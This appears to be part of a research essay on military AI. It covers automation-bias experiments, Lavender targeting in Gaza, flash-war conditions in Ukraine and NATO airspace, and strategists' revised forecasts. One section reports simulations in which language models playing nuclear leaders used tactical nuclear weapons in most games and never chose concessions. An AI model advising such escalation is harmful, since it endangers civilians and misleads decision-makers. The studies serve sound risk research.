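Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Coco distinguishes it from complacency in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*. A biased operator trusts the machine despite contrary information from other sources, while a complacent one becomes less vigilant. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Military lawyers who defend Israel's use of AI also take automation bias seriously. An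 article in the legal journal JUSTICE lists it among the technical challenges but states firmly that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested for automation bias in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real targeting system. They published the results in July 2026 as *Black Box Warfare*. According to the Minerva Center's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they planned to have people in simulated scenarios assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. If participants deferred to machines, they would approve more strikes when the intelligence came from AI.

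*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when many civilians were at risk. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led participants to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully.

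This is good evidence that soldiers don't trust a recommendation more simply because it came from a machine, but weaker evidence that they check recommendations well enough. If officers approved 80 of 100 recommendations from human analysts and 70 of 100 from software, they would be more wary of the software. But if only 50 of the software's recommendations deserved approval, they would still have approved at least 20 bad ones.

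In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right in some trials and wrong in others, at random.

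In the easier trials, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the public. The totals behind these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The difference may come from military training, but the cadets also knew more about AI, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

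Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each completed five easier trials, and the AI gave advice in four out of nine trials, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues warn that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

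Australian researchers found no clear effect in either direction. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 trainee officers each watched 12 short videos of a person approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those that recognition software adds, some of them wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one set of videos, what the person carried mattered far more, and participants made more wrong decisions about people with cameras than about people with rifles. A study of this size could miss a modest effect, and the researchers had warned participants that the labels might be wrong.

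### From the experiment to the targeting room

Officers reviewing targets in Gaza had more reason to defer than the participants in these experiments did. The Australian trainees could see the person, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. An officer reviewing a name from Lavender had little independent evidence unless someone took the time to collect it.

Experience with a system also affects how much people rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Participants in an experiment use an unfamiliar system for a few minutes, whereas Israeli officers could use Lavender for weeks after a check in which it was judged right nine times out of ten.

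A survey also does not reproduce the pressure of a superior shouting for more targets or of knowing that thousands of names are waiting. One reader at Schneier on Security suggested that people may be more careful when researchers are watching. Another reader there, summarising the paper, wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, the mood in Israel after 7 October could have raised approvals whether the advice came from a person or a program.

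The experiment and the testimony from Gaza seem to conflict most over strikes that endanger many civilians. In the experiment, aversion to the software was strongest for these strikes, but Abraham's sources described approving names for them in seconds. Their accounts may be unrepresentative, or wartime pressure may have overcome their doubts. Serhan (2024) also reports in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare* that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to the programs.

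Orders could explain the conflict better than trust, because someone who dislikes a program may still obey an order to accept its lists without checking them. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with a bias in the operator.

Software can also narrow a decision before anyone reviews it. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" in which some options never appear. For instance, a program that tells officers when a man has come home may never show them the option of attacking him on an empty road. An officer could examine the proposed strike carefully and still miss the better choice. The article attributes the problem to institutions that reward throughput. An experiment about approving or rejecting one strike would not detect it.

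Together, the experiments make it less likely that a natural tendency to trust machines caused the hasty approvals in Gaza. Orders, pressure to produce targets and the design of the process are more plausible causes, and an army can change all of them without changing its software.

### Restraint when the targets are lawful

Shereshevsky worries more about a danger that would remain even if every reviewer were careful and every target lawful. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany developed the argument in *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War*, published in the same volume as Dorsey and Bo's article.

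The law of war permits armies to attack enemy fighters and military objects but does not oblige them to attack every one. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The AI system removes much of the practical limit that had kept the army far below the legal maximum.

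Staffing used to limit other armies in a similar way. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 Americans using Maven, the US military's targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The rule of proportionality doesn't limit total civilian deaths as strikes multiply, because it applies to each attack separately. The civilian harm expected from an attack must not be excessive compared with that attack's military advantage. If each strike kills two civilians and is lawful, 100 strikes kill 200 people and 10,000 kill 20,000 without any strike breaking the rule. Shereshevsky and Shany have considered a stricter test for strikes that rely on targeting software.

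Humans can hold back when the law would allow them to kill. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses this ability as an argument against autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the law better than people do. Officers who use decision-support systems keep this ability, but they may rarely use it if their superiors expect them to attack every lawful target.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the restraint argument rests on theory, not data. A longer target list need not produce more strikes, since a commander could use it to choose the few targets that matter most or endanger the fewest civilians. Software can also help commanders consult more sources, as JUSTICE argues. Shortages of aircraft and bombs can still hold an army back, as they reportedly did when the Israeli army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants, but that example also shows that the army's other limits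 had not restrained it.

The argument is most worrying in a war between bitter enemies, where moral and political reasons for holding back are already weak and a shortage of targets may be one of the few restraints left.

### Software or policy

Many writers think AI gets too much of the blame for Gaza. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argued in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem, but that people had decided how to use it.

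Strong evidence supports the policy explanation. Commanders reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept per strike far above the 2014 level, and no program required them to. US forces had also used a fixed limit, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", in Iraq and Afghanistan before the current systems existed. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the habit of reducing such decisions to numbers back to the Vietnam War. Early in the 2023 war, the Israeli military spokesperson Daniel Hagari said the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage".

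RUSI researcher Noah Sylvia inferred in *Israel's Targeting AI* that the Israeli army had anticipated and accepted most of the civilian harm from its air strikes, because the air force could choose among precise weapons with different warheads and knew a great deal about the places it bombed. If that is right, better checks on the software would have prevented only the harm that came from mistakes, which was the smaller part.

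Kahn and colleagues cite a Washington Post investigation to suggest that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. But both accounts could be true, because a commander can accept a low level of confidence and also give officers very little time.

The main reply is that an army's capacity shapes the policies it adopts. A plan to bomb tens of thousands of low-ranking men at home requires their names and addresses, and commanders might never have proposed one without software to supply them. One officer quoted by Bo and Dorsey said, "Because of the system, the targets never end."

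A high volume of targets can also weaken formal safeguards. Sylvia initially wrote that military lawyers had to approve every target, even when there were hundreds in a day, but later doubted that they had rigorously examined every strike. In a piece published by IEMed (2025), Sylvia also argued that targeting systems absorb their builders' biases and can make existing practices worse. In +972 Magazine, the technology writer Brian Merchant blamed military agendas more than AI, but added that AI gives armies a rationale for pursuing those agendas.

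The effects of the two causes also multiply. The following invented figures show civilian deaths when software raises the number of strikes from 100 to 400 and a looser policy raises the average deaths per strike from two to eight.

| | Strict policy: 2 deaths per strike | Loose policy: 8 deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Without software: 100 strikes | 200 | 800 |
| With software: 400 strikes | 800 | 3,200 |

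A looser policy or a longer list alone adds 600 deaths, but together they add 3,000. The remaining 1,800 deaths occur only when both changes are made, so nobody can say what share of the 3,000 the software caused. Either a stricter policy or a shorter list would have prevented most of the 3,000.

In Gaza, policy best explains why the army accepted so many civilian deaths in a single strike. Software probably helped the army keep finding people and buildings to attack for weeks, but the army had chosen to build that software, so this new capacity was also partly a result of policy.

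### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The army's records would be the most useful evidence. For each target, they would need to show whether software or an analyst first proposed it, how long people reviewed it, whether they could reject it, and how many civilians the army expected to kill and how many it did kill. The policy explanation would become stronger if software-generated and hand-picked targets of the same importance led to similar numbers of wrongful deaths under the same rules. Bo and Dorsey's explanation would become stronger if the software's targets received less scrutiny and were wrong more often.

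Changes during the war could help researchers separate the causes. If policy was the main cause, deaths per strike should have fallen and risen with the reported limit on civilian deaths. A jump in mistaken targets when the army began to adopt Lavender's lists without further checks would suggest that this procedure was a cause. Researchers would have to account for other events, such as the evacuation of northern Gaza and the ground invasion.

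Another army with similar software but stricter rules would provide a comparison with Israel's. The United States reportedly struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 attack on Iran, with help from Maven and Anthropic's Claude. Low civilian losses at that pace would support the view that rules matter more than speed. But Lindsay cites evidence that an American missile hit a girls' school beside a naval base and killed about 175 people, possibly because of an intelligence failure. Iran is also a poor match for Gaza, where the Israeli army bombed people in their homes in a small, crowded territory.

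Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without such systems, or would attack as many targets as people could find. No experiment can answer that, but one could test deference under more realistic conditions. Researchers could give some officers ten names to review and others a thousand, attribute half the names to software and half to human analysts, and include names known to be wrong. In some groups, a superior would demand more approvals. If officers missed more mistakes in the long lists whatever the source, the problem would be volume. If they missed more only when the names were attributed to software, it would be automation bias. If the mistakes rose mainly when the superior intervened, it would be command pressure.

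## Whether either war tested the danger of accidental escalation

Neither war produced a flash war, but neither was likely to. People still piloted or supervised most of the drones in Ukraine, and in Gaza only one side had advanced automated systems. Governments had hours or days to respond to the incidents that could most easily have spread the war beyond Ukraine.

### What a flash war needs

Scharre's warning implies five conditions:

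1. Both sides use automated systems.
2. Those systems react to each other.
3. They have the authority to use force without asking anyone.
4. They act faster than people can understand and stop them.
5. The conflict has room to grow, for example to new weapons, places or countries.

Suppose two rival navies send armed drone boats into the same strait during a crisis. The boats on each side are allowed to fire at anything within 500 metres, and they call in nearby boats when attacked. A wave carries one boat too close to an enemy boat, which fires. The drifting boat's fleet fires back and calls for support, which brings more boats within 500 metres of each other. A minute later dozens of boats are shooting, and officers watching from shore can't tell who started it.

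Removing any one condition would probably prevent this escalation. If the boats needed an officer's approval before firing, the officer might notice that the intruder was drifting. If the two countries were already sinking each other's ships every day, the clash would be one more battle in an existing war.

Each reaction also has to trigger more reactions. In the flash crash, each sale encouraged more selling, and in the strait, each shot brings more boats into range. Many fights between machines lack this feedback. When an interceptor drone rams an attacking drone, both are destroyed and neither triggers the launch of another.

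### How the two wars compare

| Condition | Ukraine | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Automated systems on both sides | Partly, though people piloted or supervised most drones | No, Hamas had nothing comparable to Israel's systems |
| Systems that react to each other | Mainly in jamming and air defence | No, Israeli targeting software analysed people and buildings |
| Authority to use force | Usually limited to a target or type of target that a person had chosen | No, officers approved the strikes |
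| Too fast for people to intervene | Only in the last seconds of some attacks and interceptions | No, leaders had days to change course |
| Room to escalate | Little inside Ukraine, but a great deal beyond it | Yes, towards a wider regional war |

Air defence over Ukraine came closest to testing this danger, because software on an interceptor can react to a drone that is too fast for a pilot. But the interceptor is authorised only to destroy that drone, so a mistake wastes an interceptor or, at worst, destroys a friendly aircraft. Israel's Iron Dome system also calculates within seconds where a rocket from Gaza will land, but an unguided rocket cannot react to Iron Dome.

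In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that the drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not really work together, and he did not describe the conflict as a flash war in the making. He feared a war in which swarms of thousands of drones on both sides would respond to each other along an entire front, but he thought it might be several decades away. Even Kasapoğlu, who calls the conflict in Ukraine a hyperwar, writes that people still carry out, supervise or authorise attacks.

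The fighting in Ukraine was also so intense that a mistake could hardly escalate it. A Russian drone that hits the wrong apartment block in Kharkiv does not change the course of the war, because Russia already attacks the city. The remaining ways to escalate were the use of nuclear weapons and the entry of NATO countries, and neither side had authorized a machine to take either step.

### Why the missing flash war is weak evidence

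A drone attack counts as a test only if all five conditions hold, so millions of attacks without a flash war are less reassuring than they sound. Suppose someone is undecided about whether flash wars are impossible or each genuine opportunity has a 1 per cent chance of producing one. After a war without a flash war, that person should believe in the danger less, by an amount that depends on how many genuine opportunities there were.

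| Genuine opportunities | Chance of no flash war if the danger is real | Remaining belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% |
| 100 | 37% | 27% |
| 300 | 5% | 5% |

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza belong at or near the top of this table. They give little evidence about what would happen if two automated forces met in a crisis.

Scharre's idea can still be tested, because outsiders can observe most of the conditions, and a long series of crises that met them without escalating would count heavily against it. The wars also provide evidence about how soon the conditions will appear. Russia and Ukraine had strong reasons to automate, but after more than four years people still chose most of the targets. That makes flash war seem further off than a reader of the 2010s texts might have expected, although both armies were testing drones that select targets without human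 input.

Peacetime tests cannot supply the missing evidence, as Scharre had already pointed out. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that opposing military AI systems will therefore probably first interact in a real confrontation, and that miscalculation there is almost certain. "Almost certain" is too strong for an event that nobody has observed, but the essay is right that there is little to base a forecast on.

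### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled deep into Russia on trucks. The roofs of wooden cabins on the trucks opened by remote control, and the drones flew out towards parked bombers. Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took more than 18 months to prepare. The security service said drones that lost their signal could use AI to continue along a planned route. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials put the number at about 20 and thought around ten of those were beyond repair.

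Some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons. Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia can consider using nuclear weapons if an attack on critical facilities would disrupt its ability to retaliate. The raid could therefore have escalated much further than an ordinary strike.

Russia's leaders had days to decide how to respond to the raid, although guards at the bases had only minutes to react. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump on 4 June that Russia would have to respond, and on the night of 5 June it attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles. The attack was large, but Russia had carried out similar ones before. Russia could wait because its nuclear missiles on land and in submarines were untouched, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up the raid. A raid like this in a crisis between two nuclear powers would be much more dangerous, because the side that lost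 its bombers might fear that missiles were coming next.

The raid was a deliberate act by people, with automation as a backup for the radio link. It shows that a government can absorb a serious shock to its nuclear forces when it has time to think, but it doesn't show what would happen in an accident between machines.

### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland had recorded 19 violations of its airspace over about seven hours. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia uses to distract air defences. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down three or four of the drones, the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory.

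Polish leaders regarded the incursion as deliberate. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent some drones off course. Whatever the cause, the drones followed their routes or drifted until they crashed or a jet destroyed them. They did not react to the jets, and no Russian system responded to the shots.

Polish commanders had seven hours, which was enough time to close airports and call in allies. Poland then requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can use when it feels threatened, and NATO sent more forces to its eastern flank. Nobody attacked the launch sites in Russia. The alliance could use force over Poland without killing any Russians because the aircraft it shot down were unmanned, and this made it easier for both governments to stop there.

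### Drones over Latvia

The Latvian case involved a navigation error that Russia probably caused. A long-range drone typically flies to a series of map coordinates and checks its position with satellite signals. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. If a drone flying north through Russia wrongly calculates that it is 50 kilometres too far east, its autopilot turns west to compensate and may carry it into Latvia.

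On 7 May 2026, two drones crossed into Latvia from Russia and damaged four empty tanks at a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that nobody was hurt. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. Similar incidents in all three Baltic states that spring make his explanation plausible, although Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia.

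The drones' software may have contributed too. According to BB.LV's *Why Ukrainian Drones Attacked the Oil Depot in Rezekne* (2026), the head of the Latvian armed forces' drone centre suggested that an AI component in their navigation could explain why both hit the same depot, though this was only an assumption. If it is right, the software may have been looking for fuel tanks and mistakenly targeted some in Latvia.

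A drone flying at an assumed 160 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to get from the border to Rēzekne, but the authorities took longer than that to send phone alerts. Emergency calls about the depot began at around 3:30, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones enter NATO airspace, one hits oil tank in Latvia* (2026). The Public's *Russia attacked Latvia with two drones* says the first alerts went out near the border at 4:09 and in Rēzekne at 4:43, more than an hour after the calls began. NATO jets took off but shot nothing down. Army Technology reports that their pilots had to identify a target by sight and be sure of not endangering civilians before they could fire.

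This slowness was bad for residents, but it helped prevent escalation. The drones had flown in from Russia, and both headlines blamed Russia. An automated defence that retaliated against the country they flew in from would have attacked Russia over a Ukrainian mistake. Officials had time to find out more, and the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, said the same day that the drones were probably Ukrainian.

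Russia's defence ministry said it had detected six drones over Latvia and shot one down after it entered Russia, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. A Russian air-defence crew could also mistake a drone arriving from Latvia for an attack by a NATO country.

The incident led Sprūds to resign, and DW (2026) reported that it ultimately brought down the governing coalition. Sprūds had meanwhile dropped the government's cautious explanation for holding fire and said that drones must be shot down. On 8 June Latvia's military shot one down, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*. Tricarico (2026) reported in *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten* that warning apps in the Baltic states were going off almost daily by the end of that month.

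Frequent alarms give governments a reason to fire sooner and to automate more of the decision. Doing so would bring the region closer to some of the conditions for a flash war, though an automated gun allowed to fire only at drones over its own country could still do little to widen a conflict.

### A slower route through human decisions

Software could also contribute to escalation even when people make every decision, a concern that predates both wars. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2018), a researcher at the think tank RAND said AI might make people believe they would lose if they hesitated, which would give them "itchier trigger fingers" even though they were nominally in control.

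Faster analysis can either relieve that pressure or add to it. Suppose a leader has 20 minutes before incoming missiles land, and staff need 12 of them to check the warning, which leaves eight for the decision. If software cuts the check to four minutes, the leader can think for 16 minutes or act eight minutes sooner. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI might give leaders more time in this way. But if each side suspects that the other will use the time it saves to strike first, both have a reason to hurry.

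The AI Frontiers essay treats weapons that leave less time from the start as the greater danger. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders could cut this to less than ten because they manoeuvre around sensors and are detected late. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to reject them. But the gliders are a weaker example of AI's effects, because much of the lost time comes from their flight path.

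Shared errors are another danger. If three advisers each independently misread a warning 10 per cent of the time, all three will be wrong together in one case in 1,000. If all three rely on the same program and it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they could all be wrong in 100 cases in 1,000, and their agreement would look just as convincing to the leader.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining. Neither war offers a clear public example of leaders escalating because software misled them.

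### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulations to study what AI advisers might recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

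Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that player knew the change was accidental. This reproduces part of Scharre's problem, in which an opponent sees what a machine did but not why.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. They reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

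GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios could explain some of the difference. A deadline in these games set the final turn and didn't give the model less time to think. The result suggests that the prospect of imminent defeat can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure the effect of machine speed.

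The rules probably encouraged escalation, because the player who chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Real leaders, unlike the players, have to live in the country afterwards. Accidents could occur throughout the tournament, so the results do not show how many crises would have escalated without them.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler and much larger test. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose from fixed lists of actions. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the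 time.

The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and in 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may reflect real strategy rather than bias. The disagreement between identical runs is more troubling for an adviser in a crisis, because a leader who asked once would not know that asking again might give the opposite advice.

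Part of the gap between Payne's 95 per cent and Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2 per cent arises because the first is a share of games and the second a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and opponents that escalated in return. A low rate for single answers can therefore add up to a much higher risk over a long crisis.

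Neither study included human players for comparison, and developers have since released newer models. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions also left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Payne's games come closer to a flash war, with two automated players that react to each other and have full authority and room to escalate. But the games don't include a person trying to stop the players in time.

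### People as the likelier cause

The AI Frontiers essay concludes that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon but makes it more likely that people will start one. It argues that political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. It also argues that armies have little reason to automate nuclear decisions, because they want AI to find moving targets, and most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use.

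In this account, the danger comes from leaders who fear falling permanently behind, misjudge a rival's software or believe that AI rewards whoever strikes first. European leaders made a similar mistake before 1914. They thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but trench warfare showed otherwise.

The events in Ukraine and Gaza offer limited support for this view. People planned the raid on the bombers, widened the bombing of Gaza, and decided not to retaliate over Poland and Latvia. However, the argument is strongest for nuclear launches, and a flash war could begin with conventional weapons that already have permission to fire. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that soldiers can follow a vague order to defend themselves without starting a war. Whoever programs an autonomous patrol has to turn that order into exact rules before a crisis, and a bad rule could start a fight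 that no leader wanted.

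## How strategic writers revised the two ideas

Scharre and Husain, who helped popularize "flash war" and "hyperwar", both kept their ideas after the wars in Ukraine and Gaza began. Scharre now puts machine-dominated war several decades away, while Husain writes that armies already accept hyperwar as a fact. Both made forecasts before 2022, so comparing those with their later statements shows directly what changed. Most other writers in the debate broadened, repeated or rejected other people's predictions.

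### Scharre's timetable

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre repeated his warning about flash war and gave a rough timetable for the spread of machine control.

| Time from late 2025 | What Scharre expects |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 years | More drones with gradually more autonomy, and probably a few isolated uses of autonomous weapons |
| 15 to 20 years | Small swarms that scout or strike targets people have approved, and wider use of autonomous weapons |
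| 30 to 40 years | Something close to hyperwar, in which people may be unable to manage the tactics |

Scharre forecasts that the last stage will arrive between about 2055 and 2065, whereas Allen and Husain set their fictional naval battle in May 2027. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because the 2027 scene shows the defence of a single ship, while Scharre is forecasting when fighting of that kind will spread along a whole front. He points out that countries have had automated missile defences since at least the 1980s.

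Scharre expects armies themselves to cause most of the delay. They have to imagine a force of cooperating robots, get it through their purchasing rules and then work out how to fight with it. The change may also clash with how service members see themselves. He points to the US Air Force and Army, which fly almost the same drone. Air Force crews call themselves pilots and wear flight suits in a cockpit on the ground. The Army, where being a pilot carries little prestige, calls its crews operators and adopted automatic take-off and landing sooner.

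Ukraine appears in the interview mainly as evidence of how far armies still have to go, since its mostly piloted drones did not yet cooperate. If 100 drones hunting ten tanks each pick their own target, 40 may dive on the nearest tank and none on the farthest. A swarm that shares information can send ten at each tank and redirect the spare drones once a tank is burning. Software for this has begun to reach the war. Kasapoğlu describes Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose programs let large numbers of cheap drones act as one force, and says that it tests them in real operations.

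Scharre also doubts that even a fully automated war would be over in minutes, except perhaps in cyberspace. Missiles and aircraft still need time to travel, so he thinks an exchange of missiles might last up to ten hours, and a rapid invasion days or weeks. He has reason to be careful about predicting short wars, since he admits he was among the many analysts who expected Russia to beat Ukraine within about 30 days. He explains Ukraine's survival by factors that are hard to measure in advance, such as morale, leadership and the will to fight.

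His account of accidental escalation has become more modest in one respect. He now uses the example of a peacetime accident, such as a collision between Chinese and American drone boats in the South China Sea. He doesn't think this would start a full-scale war by itself unless leaders wanted an excuse, and he says history offers no real examples of accidental wars. He worries that neither government would know whether the other had meant the collision, and that both might feel they had to look strong.

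To reduce that danger, he suggests an agreement on how autonomous craft should behave near each other, modelled on the Cold War agreement about encounters between American and Soviet forces at sea. He also still wants circuit breakers. For example, a patrol boat might fire two warning shots and then wait for an officer to authorise any further action.

Scharre's timetable assumes that armies change slowly, but a war for survival can make them change much faster. He thought the US Army might need five to ten years to cut the time between a satellite image and an artillery strike from hours to minutes, while Ukrainian units were already striking within minutes of a sighting. He predicted isolated uses of autonomous weapons, and one came only seven months later if the Ukrainian account of the Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia is right. In the same interview, he said that AI developments he might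 once have expected by 2040 were already happening. Even so, almost four years of desperate fighting had not produced large swarms by the time he spoke. His dates are more convincing for full-scale hyperwar than for the stages before it.

### From fast weapons to fast analysis

In 2026 Scharre wrote more about AI that does the mental work of a military staff. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, published in March by CNAS, the think tank where he works, he still expected the change to take decades, but he described a broader way that people could lose control. As both sides automated to keep up with drone swarms, people would hand over so many tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, that they could no longer supervise them all and would have to trust the software.

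*How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*, published in Foreign Policy in April 2026, argued that AI could dramatically change the "cognitive speed and scale" of warfare and that the dangers went beyond autonomous weapons. By then US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran and had used AI to summarise intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes.

In the failures he has in mind, a language model might pass on only the reports that confirm an analyst's expectations, or an enemy might plant false data where the software will find it. These failures look very different from a flash crash. People in a flash war can see that something has gone wrong but cannot step in quickly enough, whereas a commander who relies on a misleading summary may have days to step in and never notice the problem.

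This broader worry has less to do with speed, since a bad analyst is dangerous at any pace, but speed makes it worse by leaving less time to check. Scharre's argument for caution is also a military one, because a fast weapon that its owners can't trust may be less useful to them than a slower one they can. After a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively stopped using the system for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

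Gaza had little visible part in this change of emphasis. In the December interview, Scharre imagined drones hunting people whom an algorithm had labelled as enemies because of their phone contacts, location and social media. This scenario closely resembles what Abraham's sources said about Lavender, except that Israeli officers approved the strikes. Scharre used it to support a possible ban on autonomous weapons that target people, arguing that such weapons leave people no way to stop being targets, whereas a tank crew can climb out and run away.

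In a June essay, Scharre (2026) mentioned the Israeli systems in only one sentence and said the operations against Iran were probably the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield. New technology therefore seems to explain his change of emphasis better than the war in Gaza does.

The June essay also weakens the prediction that the faster side will dominate. Scharre wrote that Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, and that every army and armed group will soon have similar tools. He cited a study by Stephen Biddle, the political scientist who doubted that drones had transformed the war in Ukraine. Biddle found that the average technological gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was less than three years. If rivals can buy or copy each other's software, an army's lead in speed will not last long unless it also uses the software better.

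Scharre makes an exception to his timetable for cyberspace, where weapons don't have to travel physically and attackers and defenders may have to hand control to machines much sooner. In December 2025 he thought AI models were not yet good enough at programming to power malware that adapts by itself. Six months later he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed releasing models because they feared people would use them for cyberattacks.

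### A wider meaning for hyperwar

In 2026 Kasapoğlu described the war in Ukraine as a "machine-speed adaptive hyperwar" but also wrote that fully autonomous combat had not arrived. These claims are compatible because he redefined hyperwar. He credits the 2017 article with the term, but uses it to mean a combination of AI, autonomous systems, sensors and software that compresses the decision cycle to machine speed. Under his definition, people's role changes, but they can still be involved.

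The war in Ukraine does not meet the 2017 definition, which requires human decisions to be almost entirely absent. Kasapoğlu himself writes that the conflict is moving towards "human-directed warfare with increasingly layered machine assistance". His use of the term is closer to Allen and Husain's broader description from 2018.

There is a good case for the change. No war so far has fit the original definition, so it is of little use to an army whose enemy can strike within minutes. The word "adaptive" also draws attention to the rapid changes in equipment and tactics that matter so much in Ukraine.

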